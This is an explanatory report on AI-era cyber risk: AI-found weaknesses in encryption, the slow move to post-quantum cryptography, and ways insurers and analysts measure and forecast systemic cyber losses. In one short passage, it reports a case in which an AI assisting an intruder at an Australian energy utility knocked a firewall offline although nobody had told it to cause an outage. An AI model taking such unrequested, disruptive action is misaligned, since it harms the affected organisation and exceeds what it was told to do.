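*Encryption* scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. When a customer logs in to a bank, the browser and the bank's server agree on a secret key over the open internet, then use it to encrypt the password and everything that follows. They do this with *public-key cryptography*, in which each party publishes one key and keeps a matching private key secret. Anyone who could work out the private key from the public one could read the traffic. The two most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that should make working out the private key impossibly slow.

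A *digital signature* proves who sent something and that nobody has changed it. The sender creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Signatures let a browser confirm that it has reached the real bank, a payment system confirm that a card is genuine, and a computer confirm that an update came from the software's maker. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto writes that cryptography also protects Wi-Fi networks, cars and city electrical grids.

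Nearly all of these systems use one of a few methods, so a practical break in one method would expose many of them at once. If attackers could only read encrypted traffic, they would steal passwords and secrets, but most services would keep running. Forged signatures could stop services by making malicious updates look genuine. The NotPetya attackers had to break into a software company to plant their malware in an update. Attackers who could forge signatures would not need to break into the company, although they would still have to get the update onto victims' machines.

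The damage would also depend on the cost of breaking each key. If it cost $10 million, no criminal would pay that to read one shopper's card number, but a government might pay it, or ten cents per computer, for the key that signs updates for 100 million computers.

### What "broken" can mean

A cryptographic method is broken in practice when attackers can recover its keys or forge its signatures with the resources they have. Every program that uses the method is then unsafe, even if its programmers made no mistakes, and the only fix is to replace the method everywhere.

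In a faulty implementation, the mathematics is sound but a program applies it wrongly. Heartbleed, a bug revealed in 2014, let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of servers that used the OpenSSL library. The flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL was also an implementation flaw. Patching the program fixes such flaws.

Cryptographers also call a method broken if an attack needs less work than its designers promised, even when the attack is impossible in practice. Suppose a method should take 2^128 steps to break and someone finds an attack that takes 2^100, which is about 270 million times less work. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need 40,000 years. If a later improvement reduced the work to 2^80 steps, the same machine would need two weeks.

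### The attack on HAWK

A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, though nobody has built one yet. *Post-quantum cryptography* is a set of newer methods meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. HAWK, a post-quantum signature method, had passed two rounds of expert review as a possible US standard.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. It took the model about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to recover a key:

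| Version of HAWK | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

At a billion steps a second, 2^64 steps would take 585 years and 2^38 less than five minutes. But HAWK-256 was a small version for researchers to test, and the two larger versions remained impractical to attack.

HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after Anthropic published the attack, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum. Anthropic had already shown them the attack in June. The withdrawal disrupted nobody because no product depended on HAWK. If the attack had come a few years after HAWK became a standard, manufacturers might have had to replace it in millions of devices.

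Anthropic also announced an improved attack on AES, the cipher that encrypts most data once two computers have agreed on a key. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and the attack works only on a version with fewer rounds.

### The RSA records

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of *factoring*, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a larger number. Researchers measure their progress on public challenge numbers that aren't used to protect data. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that two of these numbers were factored.

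Both are much smaller than the keys that most systems use. With the best published method, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). This gives the following comparison:

| Number to factor | Size in bits | Work compared with RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 | 862 | 0.4 times |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 1 |
| key in some old devices | 1,024 | 30 times |
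| common RSA key | 2,048 | 35 billion times |
| larger RSA key | 3,072 | more than 100 million billion times |

By the same formula, RSA-896 took about seven times as much work as RSA-250, which researchers factored in 2020. Faster computers and more money could account for much of that increase, so the records alone aren't evidence that Claude found a fundamentally better method. The records are a good reason to retire 1,024-bit keys, which a well-funded government could probably break.

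### The lattice papers of 30 November

The US standards agency, NIST, has chosen two main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their lattices are *structured*, meaning they have an algebraic pattern that makes the method more efficient. *Unstructured* lattices lack this pattern and are less efficient, but may give attackers less to exploit.

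On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the view of a group of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. The algorithm's running time is *quasi-polynomial*. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n, it grows roughly as n to the power of log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected for an attack on such lattices.

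Slow growth helps an attacker only if n is large enough. Suppose the older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ n)². These formulas are invented, but they show the effect:

| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |

The new attack does better only in the last row, where both attacks would take far too much computation to be practical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions with the new attack.

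CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but nobody knows whether improvements will reduce the computation it needs at the sizes in use. The group advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. In *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Woollacott (2026) reported that Britain's NCSC also told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

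Some of Anthropic's other results suggest a lower risk, because they strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on these lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda was also somewhat reassured about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, arguing that the labs were evidently examining them and that this was the best attack they had found.

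A failed search for attacks is better evidence when outsiders know how thorough it was. CIRG has therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, how much effort they spent and which methods resisted attack. It also notes that other researchers recently used an OpenAI result to find slightly faster ways to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers. Two theoretical advances against structured lattices in a short time are a good reason to keep an unstructured method ready as a backup.

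### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days after the lattice papers, three US agencies reported a different problem in a joint statement published by the NSA. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate release, the NSA described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

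These descriptions are compatible. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later, so a weakness that takes ten years to become usable still matters for a military secret that must be kept for 30 years, though much less for a card payment made tomorrow.

Britain's NCSC confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

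On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in cryptographic standards while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching a faulty program won't remove them, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The next day, CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) noted that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely.

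The public therefore cannot know how much an attack would cost, whether it needs a quantum computer, or whether anyone else has found it. The people giving the official reassurances have seen the evidence, but some of them also have reasons to avoid a panic.

Many specialists suspect that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which websites and phones use widely, are insecure. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred this from NSA guidance that told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that the NSA usually recommends only one option of each type, so leaving a method off its list does not mean the method is insecure.

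*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the same guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be strange advice if RSA had been broken. However, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that a common 256-bit curve was broken, though possibly only in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Elliptic curves are the most likely candidate, but the evidence consists of hints and one unnamed source.

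Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third group could probably do the same, and it might be a foreign government that tells nobody. This is a good argument for letting AI companies search, and the companies made it in their statement. The argument against searching is that someone could steal a discovery or turn it into a weapon. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief research officer had recently told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, for fear that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". A sensible compromise would be to have a small, closely guarded team do this work, with a plan for warning the public.

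### Why replacement takes years

Organisations have to replace cryptography in many places, often in a fixed order. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) covers network protocols, software libraries, special hardware, certificate-issuing systems and ordinary applications. A bank may be unable to change its payment software until the hardware that stores its keys supports the new method. NIST also has a queue of cryptographic products waiting for testing, and a NIST official told CyberScoop that the queue would be shorter if the agency had not lost staff.

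The official deadlines reflect this. Matishak and Martin describe those in a US executive order from June, while Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) summarise NIST's:

| Who set the date | What must happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | finish moving their own systems | first half of 2027 |
| US executive order | new key agreement in the most important federal systems | 2030 |
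| UK NCSC | move the highest-priority systems | end of 2030 |
| US executive order | new signatures in the most important federal systems | 2031 |
| NIST | discourage RSA and elliptic curves, then forbid them | after 2030, then after 2035 |

NIST will probably make its dates earlier, as it promised on 3 December to publish a faster timetable soon. The NCSC has kept its date but stressed that meeting it is not optional.

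Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. That figure is high, but a few popular websites and browsers carry much of the traffic. A factory controller that sends one short message an hour barely affects the percentage, whether or not it is protected.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that most web servers and browsers, as well as Signal and iMessage, support ML-KEM for key agreement, but far fewer systems use ML-DSA for signatures. Organisations had good reason to start with key agreement, since spies can record traffic now and decrypt it later, while attackers can't forge signatures until they can break the signature method. As a result, however, software updates, where a break could cause the most disruption, still mostly depend on older methods.

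### How a rushed migration could break old systems

The smallest signature from the new ML-DSA method takes up 2,420 bytes, about 38 times as much as a typical 64-byte elliptic-curve signature. An old device may have set aside too little memory for the larger signature, or an old firewall may reject the longer message.

Both ends of a connection also have to support the same encryption method. Suppose 500 of a payment company's 50,000 card terminals cannot use the new method. If the company switches off the old method overnight, those 500 stop working. If it runs both methods for a year, it can find and replace those terminals first, but an attacker may be able to trick newer terminals into using the old method.

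Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and cites November's air traffic failure as an example of the disruption a network change can cause. Ryan similarly warned, after the lattice results, that people who hurried to change keys or methods were more likely to expose their data by mistake than to protect it. As with hurried patches, the danger is greatest when many organisations make the same change at once.

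Systems designed for *crypto agility* are easier to change. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines agility as the ability to replace cryptographic methods while preserving security and continuing to operate. CIRG also recommends *hybrids*, which combine methods based on different mathematics. If an attacker must break both methods to break the hybrid, organisations can adopt a new method without relying on it completely.

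Neither approach helps a device whose maker permanently built one signature method into its chips. The device will reject updates signed with a new method, but if the maker keeps using the old one and someone breaks it, the device may accept a forged update. The owner would have to replace or disconnect the device, and many owners will not know which method their devices use until an update fails.

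## How is the risk of a widespread failure measured?

Analysts have to estimate the risk of a widespread failure indirectly, because the worst failures people fear haven't happened. They combine capability tests, which show what an AI model can do; incident records, which show what has already gone wrong; and loss models, which estimate what an event would cost. None of these can replace the others. Even if a model takes over a simulated network in every attempt, we don't know how many people would use it against real networks, how many organisations they would reach or how much damage they would do.

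Incident records describe real harm, but they lag behind the technology. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that, in the NCSC's annual review, 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. The review also found that recent state-backed attacks had mostly exploited known vulnerabilities. These findings are good evidence about the past year, but they can't show the risk from methods that attackers have yet to try.

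Causes are also hard to identify from incident records. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) cites figures from the insurance broker Marsh showing that reported incidents rose as AI improved. AI may well be part of the reason, but reports can also rise because more companies buy insurance or notice break-ins.

### From attempts to losses

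A simple formula connects the different kinds of evidence:

expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × systems reached per success × loss per system

Suppose that attackers try 200 times a year to break into suppliers whose software many organisations share. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, so one succeeds in an average year. It reaches 2,000 systems and costs $50,000 at each, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. All these numbers are invented, and real analysts would be unsure of every one. The table shows what happens when one input varies and the others stay the same:

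| Input | Central guess | Plausible range | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 100 to 400 | $50 million to $200 million |
| Chance of success | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.5% | $20 million to $500 million |
| Systems reached | 2,000 | 20 to 200,000 | $1 million to $10 billion |
| Loss per system | $50,000 | $20,000 to $125,000 | $40 million to $250 million |

Doubling any input doubles the loss, so the input we know least about, the number of systems reached, matters most. Real events have varied even more than the wide range used here. The PHP firewall campaign compromised about 25 machines, the October freezer attacks hit about 700 businesses, and CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers.

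Capability tests mainly help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. Incident records help estimate how many attacks are attempted and the losses they cause, although they miss attacks that nobody noticed. To estimate how many systems an attack would reach, analysts need to know who runs the same component, how quickly its supplier could withdraw a bad update and which organisations could manage without it. Few public data sets cover this, so even a perfect test of AI hacking ability would leave most of the uncertainty in this example.

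AI companies' safety rules mostly consider only what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the levels of cyber ability at which the companies promise extra safeguards, and found that many are defined only by test scores or narrow scenarios. Meta's rules start from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams. The AI company Magic's rules include whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. The number of extra attempts is easier to estimate from a tenfold fall in cost than from a test score.

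Jackson and colleagues propose linking tests to harm with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose a group of companies normally has 10 serious break-ins a year, and tests suggest that a new AI model will double that. If the companies have 12 break-ins the next year, that result is about 5.4 times as likely at the old rate as at the doubled one. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 84% confident in the old one, provided the companies detect break-ins as reliably as before.

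### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted attacks

The most detailed public attempt to build such a chain is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI. The paper models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of large infrastructure by skilled groups. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

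The researchers first used past cases and published statistics to estimate each number for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They calculated the chance that a whole attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of completing each step, given success at the previous one.

To connect AI test scores to the numbers in the model, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to report. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts what would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. For instance, they asked how often a ransomware gang would succeed in breaking into a small company.

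Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. They discussed their differences in a workshop, then answered again. Because one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts for all nine scenarios.

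Finally, the researchers ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. It appeared to lower the loss from espionage and from ransomware at large companies. That is hard to believe, since attackers can ignore a tool that doesn't help them. Murray and colleagues attribute the apparent decrease partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out the largest losses.

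The human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate. Nine of the 43 people invited agreed to take part, so the group was small and possibly unrepresentative.

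Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. The models are more useful for showing where people disagree. For example, if one expert expects AI to double the number of ransomware gangs and another expects no change, later police and insurance data could show who was closer.

The models' inputs also need updating. At the time of the study, the best AI systems solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The researchers also estimated losses if an AI could solve every task, and these were significantly higher. After the progress of 2026, that scenario is probably closer to current capabilities than the original one.

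The larger gap for systemic failure is that none of the nine scenarios describes an attack that spreads through a shared supplier, as NotPetya did. They are estimates of the yearly cost of many separate attacks. A large rise in ransomware at small companies would be expensive, but it wouldn't necessarily shut down many companies on the same day.

### How insurers model many claims at once

Insurers have a strong reason to study shared dependence. A fire in one customer's warehouse usually doesn't affect the others. But suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and 3,000 of them use the same cloud provider. If an outage led a third of those 3,000 to claim $200,000 each, it would cost the insurer $200 million. Insurers call this build-up of linked exposure *accumulation*.

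An accumulation model starts with a list of the technologies that customers share. It then simulates thousands of possible years of attacks and outages and adds up the claims in each year. *Machine State of Mind* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum) describes how the risk modeller CyberCube breaks an event into an attacker, a method, a shared technology and the resulting harm. AI can affect every part. It can act as the attacker, speed up the method or be the shared technology that fails, for example when a popular model goes offline or many companies adopt a flawed version of it.

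It is hard to find out how much each customer depends on AI. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan may show that a company uses Claude but not what it uses Claude for. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date. Partly for this reason, the 2026 report offers a way to sort AI losses but doesn't estimate their total. According to Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, the report includes a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of insurance policy, which CyberCube left blank for each insurer to complete.

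Hinton also describes a case that would be hard to place on that grid. In June, an AI helping an intruder at an Australian energy utility knocked a firewall offline, although the intruder wanted only access and nobody had told the AI to cause an outage. Cyber policies often treat attacks and accidents differently, and this case had elements of both. Most insurers haven't said whether their policies cover AI losses (Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*), so their totals may leave out claims they will later have to pay.

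CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) estimates how far an insurer's *loss ratio*, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, could exceed its plan in a year. It gives a 25% chance of exceeding the plan by 10 percentage points, a 10% chance of 20 points and a "low single-digits" chance of 30. With a 30-point overshoot, an insurer that planned to pay out $60 of every $100 in premiums would pay out $90.

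US insurers' loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points in 2019, after a serious Windows flaw and the spread of ready-made ransomware services. That doesn't disprove the model, because an event with a 3% yearly chance has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in ten years. But the loss ratio is a poor measure of systemic risk, because it rose this much without a widespread failure.

The price of insurance isn't a reliable guide either. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) takes its title from a finding by the credit-rating firm Moody's. Prices depend on competition between insurers as well as on the danger, so an insurer that wants more customers may charge less even if it expects more attacks.

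### The $3.5 trillion payments scenario

The best-known figure for a cyber catastrophe is $3.5 trillion. It comes from a scenario that Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, published with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In the scenario, a sophisticated attack hits several financial organisations at once (CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*). Payments fail, and the disruption spreads to businesses around the world.

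The $3.5 trillion is an estimate of lost economic output over five years if the attack happens. It is an average of three versions, weighted by how likely each one is:

| Version | Stated chance | Loss if it happens | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50% | about $9 trillion (inferred from the average) | about $45 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |

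The last column adds up to an expected loss of about $140 billion, one twenty-fifth of the headline figure of $3.5 trillion. A bank planning how to keep paying wages during such an attack needs the headline figure, while a government comparing the danger with floods or pandemics also needs the expected loss. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* noted that the researchers did not consider the attack likely.

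Lloyd's describes the stated chances as covering five years, but it also calls the event with a 3.32% chance a "1 in 30-year" event. A 3.32% chance over five years would make it roughly a 1 in 150-year event. If 3.32% is instead the chance in a single year, the chance over five years is about 16%. The expected loss is about $28 billion a year if the stated chances cover five years, or about $140 billion a year if they cover one.

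The scenario also predates the AI models that could take over simulated networks. If AI has doubled the chance of such an attack, the expected loss has doubled too, but the $3.5 trillion estimate would change only if AI made the attack more damaging or recovery slower.

### Why averages mislead when rare events dominate

A 1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 billion a year, but the two require very different preparation. An organisation facing the certain loss can set aside $10 billion each year and pay the bill. If it saved the same amount for the rare loss, it would have $100 billion after ten years, ignoring interest, which is only a tenth of what it would need. The chance of the rare loss happening within those ten years is almost 10%.

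Averaging past losses doesn't give a reliable estimate, because about 90% of ten-year records would contain no such event, which would put the estimated risk at zero. In most of the other 10%, the estimate would be $100 billion a year, ten times too high.

Many kinds of disaster have *heavy-tailed* losses, which means that the largest losses are rare but make up much of the total. Suppose that, on average, one event a year costs more than $1 billion, and that events are ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. The yearly chance of an event that costs more than *x* billion dollars is then about 1/*x* when *x* is large. Events costing $1 billion to $10 billion add about $2.3 billion a year to the expected loss. Events costing $10 billion to $100 billion add the same amount, and so do those costing $100 billion to $1 trillion.

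If losses followed this pattern, a record with nothing above $100 billion would miss a third of the expected cost of events up to $1 trillion. Such a record would be common, because about 82% of 20-year periods would have no larger event. There have been too few large cyber losses to know whether they follow this pattern so closely. But the human experts in SaferAI's study expected something similar. A few enormous losses raised their average above at least three quarters of the simulated results.

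The same effect raises the estimated loss in the earlier example of attacks on suppliers. If an attack is equally likely to reach 20, 2,000 or 200,000 systems, the average is about 67,000, and the expected loss is $3.4 billion a year instead of $100 million. Using a typical value for each input can therefore badly understate the risk.

Private insurers couldn't hold enough money to cover the worst cases. Lloyd's estimated in 2023 that customers worldwide had paid just over $9 billion for cyber insurance the year before, less than 1% of a $1 trillion loss. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, a study by the insurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics concluded that "extreme cyber accumulation" exceeds what the private sector can cover. Governments would have to pay for much of the damage or leave the victims to bear it. Unlike insurance, spare equipment and manual procedures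 can reduce the largest losses.

### How Britain grades events afterwards

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British non-profit, grades cyber events that could cost more than £100 million and affect several organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*. The grades run from one to five, based on the financial loss and the number of British organisations affected. The centre aims to publish a grade within 30 days (techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched*). Its staff talk to victims, technical investigators, lawyers and insurers' claims handlers, Computer Weekly reports.

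In late August 2025, a cyberattack led the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its computer systems and stop production around the world. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) put the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. It was apparently the most expensive cyber event in British history. These figures made it a Category 3 event, which requires a loss of £1 billion to £5 billion and significant harm to more than 2,700 organisations.

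Unlike NotPetya or CrowdStrike's update, the attack had one main victim. The centre still classed it as systemic because the harm spread through JLR's nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands of smaller ones, some of which cut pay or laid off staff. Lost orders caused this cascading failure, which could have happened even if the suppliers' computers were all working.

Much of the estimate was a prediction. The centre put JLR's loss at £108 million for each week without production, so a five-week halt cost about £540 million. It then assumed a steady recovery from 8 October to early January, which would cost JLR roughly another £690 million before any catch-up production. A return to full production four weeks later than assumed would have added about £216 million for JLR alone, with further losses for its suppliers. The grade is less uncertain than the figure, because every value in the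 centre's range falls well inside Category 3.

Grades like this will help test loss models. If a model predicts one Category 3 event in Britain every 20 years and four happen in the next ten, something is wrong with the model. But a grade measures harm, not its cause. The centre noted that fewer technical details had emerged than usual, and it could not say for certain whether the attack had affected JLR's factory equipment. Outsiders are even less able to tell whether AI helped the attackers.

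### What independent investigation could add

The United States had a body that could investigate causes, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden created it by executive order and modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes (Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*). It completed three reviews, covering the Log4j flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In the last, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft, which would have been unlikely to publish that conclusion about itself.

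The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone networks. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that, as a result, in November 2026 Microsoft wrote its own account of its outage and the FAA investigated the ground stop with its contractor. No federal agency published a study of the outages as a group. Senator Mark Warner said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". That fits the patching explanation but not what Microsoft and the FAA have reported.

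The old board might not have settled the matter. It couldn't force anyone to hand over evidence, it could take up a case only if the president or one of two senior officials asked, and it never reviewed an accidental outage. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, also complained that nothing prevented conflicts of interest among its members.

On 17 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the bill as a response to a series of outages. In September, Senator Ed Markey had proposed an independent board with the power to demand evidence. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

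The board's independence from CISA matters because CISA sets patching deadlines for federal agencies. A board inside CISA would have to judge whether those deadlines had caused outages, so it could have to criticise its own agency.

Investigators could supply facts missing from the risk chain, such as how many organisations ran the faulty part and whether AI wrote it. They should also study near misses, such as a bad update that a supplier caught after sending it to 1% of customers, so that the record also includes times when protections worked.

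Even a small number of investigations would help. If a board examined 20 outages and found that hurried patching had contributed to eight, the best estimate would be that it contributes to 40% of outages. If the 20 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that hurried patching contributes to many outages but far from all of them.

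## What do forecasts of large-scale breakdown claim, and on what grounds?

Most forecasts made in late 2026 are about frequent outages lasting hours or a day, and the evidence for them is fairly good. A few are about an attack or failure large enough to damage a national economy. Among the main warnings of that kind, only the one from Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, gives a probability. It puts the chance of an "economically destabilizing" attack within a year at one in three. Bridgewater's evidence shows that attacks are increasing, but this is far from enough to show that the chance is one in three.

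### Outages "like weather"

*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity. All of them, from those who want AI to advance as fast as possible to those who want to stop it, expected constant, highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months, until about May 2028. They thought outages in 2027 would become like weather, something people have to live with. Even their best case included regular outages, such as losing access to a bank or to air travel for a day, because everyone would be upgrading software and some upgrades would go wrong.

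Others expect much the same. Security experts are warning that mass outages "will soon become standard", according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *How AI Is Driving Mass Tech Outages* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that urgent patches now have to go into live systems at once and that this is "going to create instability", according to Lee's *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down* (2026). The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, quoted in Parekh's *AI* (2026), also expected more failures but blamed new technology running on very old computers.

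Agreement among 50 people is weaker evidence than it sounds, because VandeHei and Allen chose whom to talk to and left most of them unnamed, and people in these jobs read the same reports and talk to one another. VandeHei and Allen also wrote that most of the recent malfunctions seemed to come from efforts to secure systems, which doesn't match what Microsoft and the FAA have said about the two largest.

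It may fit some of the smaller ones. Parekh quotes the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that some NSA systems had failed to restart properly because of patching after the PHP flaws. Bank executives reportedly told members of Congress something similar. If Clayton is right, AI was a contributing cause of the NSA's outage, though the agency mentioned only routine maintenance.

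The forecast of frequent outages is plausible mainly because it rests on few assumptions. Organisations will have so many more patches to install that they will have more outages even if no attacker succeeds and the share of patches that fail stays the same. But a year with many scattered outages would not by itself mean that a national breakdown was close.

### Bridgewater's one-in-three chance

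Bridgewater published its figure on 13 November 2026, the day after Microsoft's email service failed. In *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, Attar and Habib (2026) wrote that the firm was using the figure to manage money. They had compiled a record of cyber incidents from company filings, public disclosures and news coverage, then adjusted it for incidents that were not yet known. They wrote that both the number of incidents and the share that people blamed on AI had "skyrocketed".

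They also used CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. By their count, the number of zero-days attackers were using had roughly doubled since the summer, when the first open models with serious hacking ability came out. The average time from disclosure to exploitation had fallen from a month to 11 days.

The adjustment for late reports affects the latest months most. If 100 incidents from last month have come to light, and in the past only 40% of a month's incidents had come to light by this point, the best estimate of the true total is 250. But if victims have started to report faster, so that 70% have already come to light, the true total is only about 143. The share of incidents blamed on AI could also rise partly because investigators now look for AI.

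Even if the growth is real, a forecaster still needs a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. No cyberattack has yet destabilised a large economy, so the yearly chance before AI was presumably low. If it was 1%, doubling the risk would raise it only to about 2%, and the risk would have to rise about fortyfold to reach one in three. For a doubling alone to produce a one-in-three chance, the earlier chance must have been about 18% a year. At that rate, there would have been only about a 13% chance of going ten years without such an attack.

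The figure therefore depends on a judgement about the future. Attar and Habib argue that attackers are only beginning to learn how to use AI and that open models will soon be able to run whole attacks without a person. They may be right. According to *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Google reported the first attacks of that kind within days. But past incidents can't show whether these changes will make a destabilising attack twice or forty times as likely.

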